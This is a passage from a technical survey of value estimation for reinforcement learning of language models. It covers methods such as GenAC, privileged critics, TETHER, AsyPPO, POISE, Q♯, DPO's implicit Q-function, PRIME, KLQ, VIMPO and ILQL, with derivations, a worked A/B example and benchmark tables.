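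Imitation brought the critic's mean squared error close to GPT-5's, and reinforcement learning then cut it by more than half:

| Predictor | With details of the policy | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, untrained as a critic | 0.299 | 0.308 |
| GPT-5 | 0.129 | 0.164 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base after imitation | 0.137 | 0.164 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base after reinforcement learning | 0.051 | 0.058 |

Skipping imitation raised the final error only to 0.056, but the analyses varied more in length. The trained critic was also better at comparing possible next steps. It gave its highest score to the best of eight candidate segments 33 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for an ordinary critic and 12.5 percent for guessing. Its error was 20 percent lower than the ordinary critic's on problems like those in training and 49 percent lower on unfamiliar general science questions.

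#### Results and cost

GenAC improved policy training modestly. After 200 steps with Qwen3-8B-Base, average accuracy on six mathematics tests was 51.9 percent with GenAC, 50.4 percent with VC-PPO and 50.2 percent with GRPO. Two more VC-PPO runs brought its average to 50.9 percent, with a best run of 51.2 percent. GenAC's lead over VC-PPO is therefore about 1 point, and it is somewhat uncertain because GenAC had only one run. The lead was still growing when training ended.

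Shan and colleagues estimate that GenAC needs 2.1 times as much computation per iteration as PPO and 3.8 times as much as GRPO. VinePPO with four continuations per prefix would need 4.3 times as much as PPO. Most of GenAC's extra computation goes to writing and learning from about 33 analyses for each 4,000-token response. With ten analyses per response, GenAC would need about 1.3 times as much computation as PPO, but they did not test how using fewer analyses affects accuracy. They trained the methods for the same number of steps, so the results don't show whether GenAC would outperform the others with equal computation.

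### Giving the critic hidden information

Another way to make value prediction easier is to give the critic useful information that the policy never sees. In August 2026, Venkatraman and colleagues at Mistral AI tested this idea and called the resulting critic a privileged value function. If z is the extra information, the critic predicts V(s, z) and the advantage is R − V(s, z). The average update stays correct if z is independent of the next token a given the prefix s, because then

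E[ V(s, z) ∇ log π(a | s) | s ] = E[ V(s, z) | s ] · E[ ∇ log π(a | s) | s ] = 0

Other responses to the same prompt and their rewards meet this condition, as a reference answer does, because the policy generates those responses separately. Later feedback from a tool generally does not meet it, because the feedback can depend on the token in question. The guarantee also requires λ = 1 or an exact critic.

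Some methods instead give hidden information to a copy of the policy and train the original to imitate the copy. This lets them use feedback on the finished response but changes the training goal. The copy may rely on facts that the original has no access to, in which case the original learns to write reasoning that it cannot support.

Venkatraman and colleagues ran four experiments, all with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and λ = 1. In each, they compared the privileged critic with an ordinary one and, where there were several responses per prompt, with a group average.

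| Task | Responses per prompt | Hidden information | Methods from highest to lowest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed reasoning puzzles | 1 | Answer | Privileged, ordinary |
| Mixed reasoning puzzles | 8 | Answer | Privileged, ordinary, group average |
| Predicting a program's input or output | 4 | The other three responses and their rewards | Privileged, group average, ordinary |
| Sudoku, one cell per turn | 4 | Solved grid | Privileged, group average, ordinary |

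The privileged critic was best every time, though only by a small margin on the puzzles with eight responses. The largest gain was on Sudoku, where an ordinary critic must in effect solve much of the puzzle to judge whether a half-filled grid can still lead to a solution. The privileged critic has the solved grid, so it only has to compare the entries.

In these tasks, the hidden information helps by making the value easier to learn. A perfect critic would not need it, because a Sudoku's starting grid already determines its solution, and other responses would add nothing to an exact estimate of the policy's chance of success. More information isn't always better, because the critic must learn how to use it. BPCO's critic, for example, predicted rewards more accurately when given the grading rubric, but the policy did not improve.

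Each experiment used two or three random seeds. The ordinary and privileged critics had the same computing resources, but both used two more eight-GPU machines than the group-average method (six instead of four on the Sudoku task). The results are therefore stronger evidence that hidden information helps a critic than that critics outperform group averages. The critics also had only 20 training updates before the policy began to learn, and a longer warm-up might have helped the ordinary critic.

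### Mixing a critic with the group average

Two of the ordinary critics did worse than a group average, which suggests using both. TETHER, the other method in *Le Critique*, uses the baseline

b = (1 − ρ) × (average reward of the other responses) + ρ × V(s)

The baseline equals the leave-one-out baseline when ρ is 0 and the critic's prediction when ρ is 1. ρ starts at 0. After each batch, the program finds the value of ρ that would have given the baseline the smallest squared error in predicting the batch's rewards, and moves its running average of ρ slightly towards that value. It doesn't use the new ρ until the next batch, because otherwise a response's own reward would influence its baseline and bias the update.

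A mixture can be more accurate than either estimate alone. Suppose there are four responses per prompt in the A/B example and the response has just passed its first token. As an estimate of the current value, the average of the other three rewards has a mean squared error of 0.1425. Of this, 0.0825 comes from sampling only three responses and 0.06 from the change in value since the prompt. Suppose the critic's mean squared error is 0.05 and its errors are unrelated to those of the group average. The best weight is then

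ρ = 0.1425 / (0.1425 + 0.05) = 0.74

and the mixture's error is 0.037.

Venkatraman and colleagues tested TETHER on the puzzles, the programming task, Sudoku and formal proofs in the language Lean. It did better than an ordinary critic on all four. It did better than the group average on the puzzles and proofs, about as well on the programming task and worse on Sudoku.

The Sudoku result is odd because ρ rose higher there than on any other task, so the critic was helping to predict rewards. The researchers suggest that the ordinary critic did badly because its poor early predictions held the policy back. That does not fully explain why TETHER, which starts with the group average, still did worse than using that average alone. This may be because TETHER minimizes the error in predicted rewards rather than the noise in the policy update. The two differ because some tokens have much larger gradients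 than others.

*EVPO* handles the same problem by switching between the critic, which it uses when the critic's explained variance is positive, and the group average, which it uses otherwise. TETHER can combine two estimates that make different errors, but switching may work better when batches are too small to estimate ρ reliably.

### Smaller critics

The critic can be smaller than the policy. *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (Liu, Obando-Ceron et al., 2026) paired a critic of 0.6 billion parameters with policies of up to 8 billion. The small critic gave useful guidance, but the policies did worse than with a full-sized critic. This seems to conflict with GenAC's finding that ordinary critics of all sizes are about equally accurate. However, the critics in that experiment were trained on a fixed policy until their errors stopped falling, whereas these small critics had no warm-up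 and had to follow a changing policy.

Averaging the predictions of two small critics hardly helped at first because the predictions were nearly identical. Both critics had started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same responses. If two critics' errors have the same variance and a correlation of c, averaging multiplies that variance by (1 + c)/2. Averaging therefore halves the variance when the errors are independent, but reduces it by only 2.5 percent when the correlation is 0.95.

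Liu and colleagues' AsyPPO makes the critics differ by dividing the responses to each prompt between them. With two critics and eight responses, each critic would train on four, but both would still train on every prompt. Giving them separate sets of prompts could make them disagree merely because they had trained on different kinds of problem. Two critics gave the best balance between accuracy and computation.

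The method also uses disagreement between the critics to adjust the policy update. Where they disagree strongly, it stops encouraging the policy to vary its choices. It sets the advantage to zero where they agree most closely, on the assumption that the policy has little left to learn there. Zeroing the advantage at 20 percent of positions raised accuracy by about 6 points when training reused each batch heavily. But two similar critics can agree on a wrong value, and dropping these positions changes the average update.

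With 5,000 training problems, AsyPPO improved on PPO by more than 6 percent for a policy with 4 billion parameters and by about 3 percent for policies with 8 and 14 billion. Two critics with 1.7 billion parameters each were enough for the largest policy. Peak memory use fell by 20 percent, but each training step was only about 20 seconds faster, out of roughly 800. The full method also includes the changes to the policy update, so these results don't isolate the effect of using small critics.

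### Reading values from the policy itself

*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn et al., 2026) removes the separate critic network. The policy's internal representations contain information about how hard a problem is and whether an answer is likely to be correct. The paper's method, POISE, extracts this information with a linear regression probe, which takes as input the policy's representations near the end of the prompt and near the end of its reasoning, plus measures of how uncertain the policy was about its tokens.

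These inputs depend on the whole response, so using them in that response's baseline would bias the update. If the probe could detect that a finished answer was correct, it would predict a reward near 1, the advantage would be near 0 and the policy would learn almost nothing from the correct answer. POISE avoids this by sampling two responses to each prompt and using each one to predict the other's baseline. It trains the probe the same way, with the other response's reward as the target.

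This swap made a large difference on mathematics problems:

| Method | Responses per prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 25.8% |
| Probe on the same response | 1 | 40.7% |
| Probe on the prompt only | 1 | 47.5% |
| PPO with a full-sized critic | 1 | 49.3% |
| POISE | 2 | 50.1% |

In a larger test, Choi and colleagues trained on 92,000 prompts from six fields, including mathematics, programming and science, and gave each method the same amount of computation. The closest comparison to POISE is RLOO with two responses per prompt, which uses the other response's reward as the baseline where POISE uses a prediction. A single reward of 0 or 1 is a very noisy estimate of the prompt's value, and POISE's probe reduces this noise by using what it learned from other prompts.

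| Average on 17 tests | Qwen3-4B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO, two responses per prompt | 56.4% | 48.3% |
| DAPO, eight responses per prompt | 56.8% | 48.0% |
| POISE, two responses per prompt | 58.1% | 49.9% |

The probe remained accurate throughout training, and in a separate test it also predicted the success of a 120-billion-parameter model. A full-sized critic needs more compute as the policy grows, while the probe needs almost none. The savings should therefore be greatest for large models, though no training run tested this at the 120-billion-parameter scale.

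POISE estimates only the value of the prompt, so every token in a response gets the same advantage, as with a group-average baseline. A version that estimated the value at each token would not need a second response for its baseline if it used only the policy's representation at that point, which does not depend on later tokens. Choi and colleagues leave token-level estimates to future work.

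## Values under a penalty for leaving the reference model

POISE estimates values from the policy's internal representations. The policy's token probabilities also contain value information under one common training objective, which rewards good responses but penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference model. The reference is usually the model before reinforcement learning. The penalty helps keep the policy from exploiting errors in the reward and from losing earlier abilities.

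### The objective and its solution

The policy π should maximize

E[R(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where R(y) is the reward for response y and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) over responses that π writes. A response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so this log-ratio is a sum with one term per token.

The soft value V*(s) is the highest expected reward that any policy can reach from prefix s after subtracting the penalties still to come. For a finished response, it is simply the reward. If the soft values one token later are known, the policy at s should maximize

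Σₐ π(a | s) [ V*(s + a) − β log( π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ) ]

Now define a candidate policy, with Z(s) as the number that makes its probabilities sum to 1:

π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) exp(V*(s + a)/β) / Z(s)

Substituting this definition turns the sum above into β log Z(s) − β KL(π ‖ π*). A KL divergence is zero when the two policies are equal and positive otherwise, so π* is the best policy and V*(s) = β log Z(s). Written out,

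exp(V*(s)/β) = Σₐ π_ref(a | s) exp(V*(s + a)/β)

The left side is the reference model's average of the same quantity one token later. Repeating this step until the response ends gives

V*(s) = β log E_ref[ exp(R/β) | s ]

where E_ref averages over the ways the reference model could finish the text.

If the reference model in the A/B example is the original policy and β = 0.1, then exp(R/β) is e¹⁰, or about 22,026, for a success and 1 for a failure.

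| Prefix | Ordinary value | Average of exp(R/β) | Soft value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.55 | 12,115 | 0.940 |
| Prompt + A | 0.75 | 16,520 | 0.971 |
| Prompt + B | 0.25 | 5,507 | 0.861 |

The optimal probability of A is 0.6 × 16,520 / 12,115 = 0.818. Using the ordinary values, 0.75 and 0.25, in the exponent gives 0.996 instead.

The best policy steers the later tokens as well as the first, so after B it can still favour the one continuation in four that succeeds. Choosing B is therefore a smaller loss than the ordinary values imply, since they would be correct if the reference model wrote everything after the first token. If the rest of the response is treated as one choice between success and failure, both rules succeed almost every time. The KL divergence is 0.60 with soft values and 0.78 with ordinary ones, so the objective is 0.940 with soft values and 0.922 with ordinary ones.

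With a reward of 0 or 1 and a small β, successes receive almost all the weight. The best policy then approaches the reference model conditioned on success, so it writes each successful response in proportion to how often the reference model writes it. A fraction 0.45/0.55 = 0.818 of the reference model's successes begin with A. In this limit, the policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each token by V(s + a)/V(s), so the reference model's ordinary values act as factors instead of exponents.

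| β | Probability of A, soft values | Probability of A, ordinary values in the exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.706 | 0.712 |
| 0.3 | 0.804 | 0.888 |
| 0.1 | 0.818 | 0.996 |
| Approaching 0 | 0.818 | 1 |

### Q♯: learning the reference model's returns

The formula with E_ref gives soft values without bootstrapping, even though each value is defined in terms of the best choices at later tokens. It needs only the distribution of rewards for the reference model's completions of each prefix, and a program can sample those rewards by running the model from that prefix.

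Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, built an algorithm on this formula. It trains a separate network on observed final rewards, which are Monte Carlo targets. Because the reference model stays frozen, the targets never become outdated, unlike those of a PPO critic. With a reward of 0 or 1, the network only has to predict the reference model's chance of success p, and

V*(s) = β log( 1 + p (exp(1/β) − 1) )

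The same network therefore works for every β. To collect data, the policy guided by the current network writes the text up to a random point, and the reference model completes it. This trains the network on prefixes that the guided policy reaches but the reference model would rarely write.

The comparison method, CD, puts the reference model's ordinary values in the exponent. Both methods use a network with 1 billion parameters to guide a model with 8 billion.

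| Reference model and test | Accuracy, unguided | Accuracy, CD | Accuracy, Q♯ | KL, CD | KL, Q♯ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 69.1% | 77.8% | 78.4% | 6.4 | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.1, GSM8K | 82.9% | 84.5% | 85.1% | 7.4 | 3.7 |
| Llama 3, MATH | 25.4% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 15.3 | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.1, MATH | 43.9% | 45.3% | 46.7% | 26.8 | 8.7 |

Q♯ is only slightly more accurate, but it stays much closer to the reference model, as we would expect from the A/B example. When rewards are 0 or 1, ordinary and soft values rank the tokens in the same order if both are exact, and differ only in how strongly they favour the best token.

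With other rewards, ordinary and soft values can even rank branches differently. Zhou and colleagues describe a choice between a branch that always earns 0.1 and a branch where the reference model earns 1 with probability 0.05 and otherwise 0. The ordinary values are 0.10 and 0.05, which favour the first branch. At β = 0.1, the soft values are 0.10 and 0.70, which favour the second, because a policy that can steer later tokens can make the rare success more likely.

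The network can be much smaller than the model it guides. A 1-billion-parameter network raised the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on MATH from 60.6 to 63.1 percent, and a 3-billion-parameter network raised it to 64.1 percent. A network that scored one candidate token at a time was about 1 point more accurate than one with an output for every token in the vocabulary. This supports the earlier argument that a separate Q head is less necessary for text generation.

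Q♯ and CD almost always found the right path in a puzzle where ordinary pretraining teaches a model to guess the first step. REINFORCE and two preference-based methods did no better than guessing. Soft values do not explain Q♯'s success, since CD succeeded without them. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the guessing shortcut is hard to unlearn once it is in the model's parameters.

A small β makes soft values very sensitive to rare successes. At β = 0.1, a prefix with no chance of success has a soft value of 0, and one with a chance of 0.001 has a soft value of 0.31. Telling them apart takes thousands of continuations unless the network can generalize from similar prefixes.

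### A language model's probabilities as action values

Taking logarithms in the formula for π* gives

β log( π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ) = V*(s + a) − V*(s)

so the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities is a soft version of the advantage. In the example it is +0.031 for A and −0.079 for B. If a policy is optimal for the penalized objective, anyone with access to both models can compute these numbers without a critic.

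Rafailov and colleagues use this relation to interpret a language model as a Q-function. A model computes a score, called a logit, for each token, then exponentiates and normalizes the logits to get probabilities. The formula for π* has this form if β times the logit equals V*(s + a) + β log π_ref(a | s). Rafailov and colleagues prove that every language model's logits are optimal soft action values for some reward function.

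This theorem holds even for an untrained model, whose logits are optimal for a reward that is not useful, so training has to connect the logits to a useful reward. Adding the same number to every logit at a position also leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the logits do not determine the level of the values.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a 2023 method, supplies it from people's choices between responses. Adding the log-ratios along a whole response cancels the intermediate values:

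β log( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) = R(y) − V*(prompt)

DPO substitutes this expression for the reward in the Bradley-Terry model. Both responses answer the same prompt, so V*(prompt) cancels, and the loss for a chosen response W and a rejected response L is

−log σ( β log( π(W) / π_ref(W) ) − β log( π(L) / π_ref(L) ) )

The program trains the policy directly on recorded comparisons, without a reward model, critic or new samples. Rafailov and colleagues interpret this as learning a soft Q-function from preferences. The log-ratios can represent any per-token reward up to a change of potential, which affects neither the best policy nor the predicted preferences.

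The same view explains why the chosen responses often become less likely during DPO training. The average log-ratio over tokens from the reference model equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is negative whenever the two models differ. Developers often prepare the reference model by fine-tuning it on the chosen responses, so those responses resemble its own samples and their probability tends to fall. The loss still decreases because the probability of the rejected responses falls further.

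### What comparisons of whole responses leave open

The theorem describes the optimum, but DPO's loss sees only sums of log-ratios. Suppose the data for the A/B prompt contain only comparisons between a successful response that begins with A and a failed one that begins with B, and that they call for a gap of 1. Two very different assignments of credit fit equally well at β = 0.1:

| Log-ratio times β | Correct credit | All credit on the first token |
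|---|---|---|
| Token A | +0.031 | +0.051 |
| Rest of the successful response | +0.029 | 0 |
| Token B | −0.079 | −0.949 |
| Rest of the failed response | −0.861 | 0 |
| Gap between the responses | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The second assignment gives B nearly all the blame for the failure, although most of the fault lies later in the response. Comparisons that included successful responses beginning with B would expose the mistake. Enough comparisons to fix the score of every possible response would also determine the token log-ratios, because the probabilities of all complete responses determine the policy. Real datasets contain only a few responses per prompt, so the credit for each token depends on how the network generalizes. Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge that the training data determine how closely the learned advantages match the true ones.

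"From r to Q*" supports token-level credit with one illustrated case. It trains a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, then takes a correct summary about a job offer and changes the salary from 38k to 250k and the position from entry-level to management. The log-ratios singled out the altered words and changed little elsewhere. This is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how often the credit is right.

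"From r to Q*" also tests the theory's prediction that searching for a likely response under the DPO model should work like searching with a value function. Keeping the five most likely partial responses at each step raised the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries by 10 to 15 percent. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and worse, which suggests that the search was exploiting errors in the learned reward.

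### Implicit process rewards

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, turned the log-ratio into a process reward model that needs no step labels. They define the score of a response as

r_θ(y) = β log( π_θ(y) / π_ref(y) )

and train the model π_θ on solutions marked correct (l = 1) or incorrect (l = 0), with the loss

−l log σ(r_θ(y)) − (1 − l) log(1 − σ(r_θ(y)))

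A step's score is the part of the log-ratio that comes from its tokens. The method also works with DPO's loss if the data contain pairs of correct and incorrect solutions.

The justification is a proposition that the sum of β-scaled log-ratios up to a prefix equals β log E_ref[exp(r_θ/β)], where the expectation is over the reference model's continuations of that prefix. This holds because the average of π_θ/π_ref over those continuations is the sum of π_θ's probabilities, which is 1. The argument works for any two language models, trained or not. It guarantees that the step scores agree with the learned score r_θ, but not that r_θ agrees with the real reward.

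The score's definition conflicts somewhat with the loss. Applied to the prompt, the proposition requires exp(r_θ/β) to average 1 over the reference model's responses. The experiments used β = 0.05, so if the reference model succeeds 55 percent of the time, its correct responses can have an average score of at most 0.05 × log(1/0.55) = 0.03, which σ turns into a success probability of only 0.507. The model can still separate good responses from bad by giving the bad ones very negative scores, but it cannot give calibrated probabilities on new responses.

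#### How well the scores rank solutions

Yuan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each. They then used it to choose among 4, 16 or 64 solutions from three models, scoring each solution by its worst step. The table gives average accuracy on MATH problems.

| Scorer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Implicit rewards, DPO loss | 50.4% |
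| Implicit rewards, cross-entropy loss | 48.4% |
| Math-Shepherd, retrained on the same data | 47.8% |
| The untrained Llama model's own token probabilities | 45.8% |

The cross-entropy version used about 1/39 as much computation for data collection and training as Math-Shepherd. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels did not help. But using the untrained model's probabilities already gave more than half of the gain over the baseline, in which a single solution from each model was correct 39 percent of the time on average.

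The trained scorers are also language models, so the researchers had them solve the problems directly. Accuracy fell from 45.2 percent for the original model to 25.8 percent for the DPO version and 28.6 percent for the cross-entropy version. The drop is hard to reconcile with the scores being accurate values. According to the theory, each trained model is the best policy for its learned score, so if that score rewarded only correctness, the model should have solved more problems than the original. The score probably ranks typical solutions well but also favours wrong solutions that the reference model rarely writes.

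#### PRIME

*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, 2025) describes PRIME, which uses these scores during reinforcement learning. The policy writes several responses to each prompt, a checker marks them, and PRIME uses the marks to update both the policy and the implicit reward model. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), each token's advantage combines the implicit rewards from that token onward with the checker's reward, using leave-one-out baselines. *rePIRL* (2026) points out that this method relies on the final reward being a log-ratio that splits perfectly into steps.

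How the learned score is split among tokens may matter less than it appears to. Without a discount, the implicit rewards from a given token to the end add up to the learned score of the whole response minus a baseline. Apart from the leave-one-out terms and clipping, the average update therefore depends on the whole response's score, and the split affects only the noise.

Hugging Face's *Eurus 2 7B PRIME* page gives the trained model an average score of 48.9, up from 32.2 after supervised fine-tuning. The model also beat Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct with about a tenth as much training data. These comparisons reflect the whole training recipe, so they don't isolate the benefit of the implicit rewards.

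#### Testing the step scores

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, tested whether implicit rewards find mistakes. They also trained an alternative that still reads its score from log-ratios but learns a target at every prefix. For a prefix with t response tokens, the score is the average log-ratio per token,

v(t) = (β/t) Σᵢ log( π_φ(aᵢ | sᵢ) / π_ref(aᵢ | sᵢ) )

and the program trains σ(v(t)) to predict whether the response succeeds, with a margin to separate successes from failures. This is the Monte Carlo target of an ordinary critic. It gives up the link to soft values, because the score now reflects success under the policy that wrote the data.

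The table shows F1 scores on ProcessBench.

| Training | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 27.8 | 42.4 | 27.5 | 31.9 |
| Implicit rewards, cross-entropy | 25.4 | 42.2 | 27.9 | 30.0 |
| Target at every prefix | 39.1 | 45.6 | 34.0 | 38.3 |

The methods were much closer when choosing among whole solutions, averaging 46.7, 46.7 and 46.8 percent for the 8-billion-parameter model. Methods that ranked whole responses well did not necessarily assign credit to steps well, as the argument about sums predicts. Part of the weakness may come from the test, since ProcessBench solutions are formatted differently from the training data. The gap was also only about 3 points for the largest model.

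Other results are consistent with poor generalization. In *FreePRM*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) report an F1 of 31.3 for an implicit reward model from the PRIME project and 53.0 for their own model, which learns from rough step labels based on the final outcome. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) cites theoretical work suggesting that token-level implicit rewards can fit the training data as well as explicit ones but often generalize poorly.

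Gao and colleagues also compared the methods in reinforcement learning, using average accuracy on five mathematics tests:

| Method | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, checker's reward only | 14.5% | 33.5% | 4.2% | 9.8% |
| PRIME | 15.2% | 34.4% | 3.9% | 9.2% |
| GRPO plus prefix-trained scores | 16.3% | 36.3% | 4.7% | 9.9% |
| The same, also updating unsampled tokens | 16.7% | 37.7% | 4.8% | 10.3% |

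PRIME beat plain GRPO by less than a point on the Qwen models and lost to it on the Llama models. The method in the last row uses the fact that log-ratios give a score for every token in the vocabulary in one pass. It can therefore adjust the probabilities of likely tokens that the policy did not write, without generating more text. It updates only tokens above a minimum probability, because the scores of very unlikely tokens are unreliable.

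### KL-regularized Q-learning

DPO and implicit rewards fit the log-ratio to labels on whole responses. KL-regularized Q-learning (KLQ), which Brown and colleagues published in August 2025, fits it to estimates of the return at every token. It writes the action value as

Q(s, a) = β log( π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ) + V(s)

where V(s) comes from a new output layer on the policy network. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so every token has the same Q and the model still writes sensible text. This solves the problem of a randomly initialized Q head.

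The loss is the average of (Q(s, a) − Ĝ)², where Ĝ is a return estimate that uses λ as in GAE and subtracts future penalties. There is no separate policy loss. If token a leads to a better result than Q predicted, reducing the error raises both V(s) and the probability of a.

The A/B example shows how repeated fitting reaches the right answer. The first responses come from the reference model, so the action values are 0.75 and 0.25, and fitting them exactly at β = 0.1 would raise the probability of A to 0.996. The same update makes the later tokens much more likely to succeed. If the rest of the response is again a single choice, the next round's values are 0.971 and 0.861, and fitting those lowers the probability of A to 0.818, the right answer. A real program takes small steps and need not overshoot.

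Brown and colleagues prove that exact KLQ updates match those of a modified PPO that replaces clipping with a penalty for moving away from the previous policy. A parameter α between 0 and 1 controls how far the targets move from the current predictions, and the corresponding PPO penalty has strength β(1 − α)/α. Their experiments used α = 1, which makes this penalty zero.

KLQ was compared with PPO by training 1-billion-parameter models to summarize Reddit posts and to reply in a dialogue. The two methods reached similar rewards at similar distances from the reference model, with equal computation per update. GPT-4o mini consistently preferred KLQ's responses, but it judged only 32 prompts per setting and the confidence intervals were wide. These results show that action-value learning can match PPO at this scale, but there is little evidence yet that it is better. KLQ was not tested on long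 reasoning, where PPO's value learning had trouble.

### VIMPO

KLQ still trains a state value. Kang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *VIMPO*, removed it in June 2026 by combining log-ratios with a group average. Their value is the ordinary expected reward under the best policy, without future penalties, which changes the identity to

β log( π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ) − β KL(s) = V(s + a) − V(s)

Here KL(s) is the divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at s. It equals the average log-ratio under the policy, so the left side averages to zero, as an ordinary advantage does.

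This definition also changes the optimum. In the A/B example at β = 0.1, again with one choice after the first token, a policy that satisfied the identity would leave the probability of A at 0.600. Steering the later choice makes success almost certain after either token, and the value excludes the penalty for that steering.

The identity should hold along the whole response, so VIMPO uses the loss

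½ [ Σₜ ( β log( π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ | sₜ) ) − β KL(sₜ) ) − (R − R̄) ]²

where R̄, the average reward of the group, estimates the value of the prompt. A second loss applies PPO's clipped update, using each token's log-ratio minus the KL term as its advantage. The reward enters only through the first loss.

At the start of training, all the log-ratios are zero and the gradient of the first loss has the same direction as Dr. GRPO's update. The two directions probably stay similar for a long time, because the experiments used β = 0.0005. At that value, a response with a reward 0.5 above the group's average would need a summed log-ratio about 1,000 above its expected level to satisfy the identity. Any token-level credit in the second loss comes from changes the policy has already made. If a token's probability has risen unusually far above the reference model's, the loss raises it further, whether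 or not the token caused the success.

The method nevertheless did better than GRPO with Qwen3-4B-Base:

| Test | GRPO | VIMPO | GRPO, noisy rewards | VIMPO, noisy rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 79.6% | 81.6% | 75.2% | 78.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 19.3% | 21.7% | 13.0% | 18.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 17.6% | 20.8% | 11.7% | 14.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 33.2% | 34.0% | 28.9% | 32.3% |
| Average | 37.4% | 39.5% | 32.2% | 35.9% |

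Kang and colleagues flipped a quarter of the rewards in the noisy runs and stopped training after 200 steps. They suggest that noise harms VIMPO less because no single wrong label directly sets the second loss. Learning was slower without that loss. Each result comes from one training run, and the comparison does not include a well-tuned critic. Calculating the exact KL term also requires both models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position.

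### When a user or tool replies

The log-ratio identities hold only when each token has a known result. When a user or tool replies, the best policy's log-ratio for a message reflects only the average soft value over the possible replies. Summing the log-ratios over an episode therefore omits the effect of the particular replies received, so the sum no longer equals the reward minus the starting value. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) derives the missing terms for agents. It still scores an agent's steps with the log-ratio between a model trained with reinforcement learning and its base version, but as an approximate signal rather than an exact reward.

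## Action values for dialogues and agents

In a dialogue or agent task, a user or tool replies to each message, so the value of sending message m after history s is an average over the possible replies:

Q(s, m) = r(s, m) + γ E[V(s′)]

Here s′ is the history including the reply, and γ is a discount per message.

A network can learn this average by predicting the return from the history up to the end of the message, without the reply. It can then score several candidate messages without sending any of them. A network that has only learned values for histories that end in a reply would need a reply to each candidate to score it.

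New interactions are also hard to collect when a person or a real device has to respond, so stored logs may be the only data. Learning from a fixed set of logs is called offline reinforcement learning, and the policy that produced them is called the behaviour policy. The average return in the logs measures that policy, which may be mediocre. Q-learning tries to estimate the value of a better policy from the same logs.

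### ILQL: Q-learning from stored text

Suppose the A/B example comes from a log. After A, the outcome depends on a user's reply, which is favourable 75 percent of the time. After B, it depends on one later choice by the writer, which the behaviour policy gets right 25 percent of the time. The average return is higher after A, but a policy that learned to make that choice correctly would always succeed after B.

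In 2022, Snell and colleagues designed implicit language Q-learning (ILQL) to find such policies. It trains two estimates at every token. Q(s, a) learns from the target r + γV(s′) with ordinary squared error. V(s) learns from Q(s, a) with a lopsided squared error, where u = Q(s, a) − V(s):

loss = τu² if u is positive, and (1 − τ)u² if u is negative

The result is called an expectile. At τ = 0.5 it is the average of the action values, and as τ approaches 1 it approaches the highest value among the logged actions. With action values of 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B, V is 0.55 at τ = 0.5, 0.72 at τ = 0.9 and 0.75 at τ = 0.99. The loss uses only tokens that appear in the logs, so overestimated values for tokens outside the logs cannot enter the target.

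Training Q and V separately also distinguishes the effects of chance from those of the model's choices. In the earlier example, where the reply to a question leads to a value of 0.90 or 0.30, squared error gives the correct average of 0.60. An expectile with τ = 0.9 over the replies would give 0.84, as if the model could choose the helpful reply.

ILQL adds a conservative penalty to the loss:

−α log( exp Q(s, a) / Σₐ′ exp Q(s, a′) )

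This raises the value of the logged token relative to every other token in the vocabulary. It has the same form as the next-token prediction loss, so it adds little computation.

To generate text, ILQL adjusts the probabilities of a model π_β that has learned to imitate the logs:

π(a | s) ∝ π_β(a | s) exp( w (Q(s, a) − V(s)) )

The multiplier w sets how strongly the values affect the token probabilities. V(s) is the same for every token, so only the differences in Q affect the result. With w = 4, the probability of A rises from 0.60 to 0.92 under the action values above. Snell and colleagues also trained a separate policy on the logged tokens, weighted by their advantages. This policy scored lower, and its results varied about six times as much with the choice of settings.

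#### Results on dialogue and comments

The main dialogue test is a game in which the model asks questions about a hidden image. It loses 1 point for each turn in which a separate program cannot identify the image from the conversation. Two harder versions also subtract 2 points when the other speaker answers "yes" or "no", or gives any uninformative answer, so the model has to learn which questions lead to such answers.

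| Method | Original reward | Yes/no penalty | Wider penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating all dialogues | −5.25 | −10.85 | −15.16 |
| Imitating the best dialogues | −5.07 | −7.48 | −9.13 |
| Values of the behaviour policy | −5.14 | −5.91 | −7.63 |
| ILQL | −5.21 | −5.57 | −6.57 |

ILQL did not help on the original reward, for which the logged dialogues were already close to optimal. It did much better than imitation on the other two rewards, but the third method, which estimates the behaviour policy's values without repeatedly improving on them, achieved about nine-tenths of that gain.

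Repeated policy improvement mattered more when models learned to write Reddit comments from real votes, which are very noisy. On a scale from 0 to 10, ILQL scored 9.83, the method using the behaviour policy's values scored 6.23, and imitation scored 4.87. When the votes came from a trained classifier instead, both value methods scored 10.

These experiments used GPT-2 small. ILQL took twice as long to train as imitation and needed three networks for training and two for generation.

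### What Q-SFT changed

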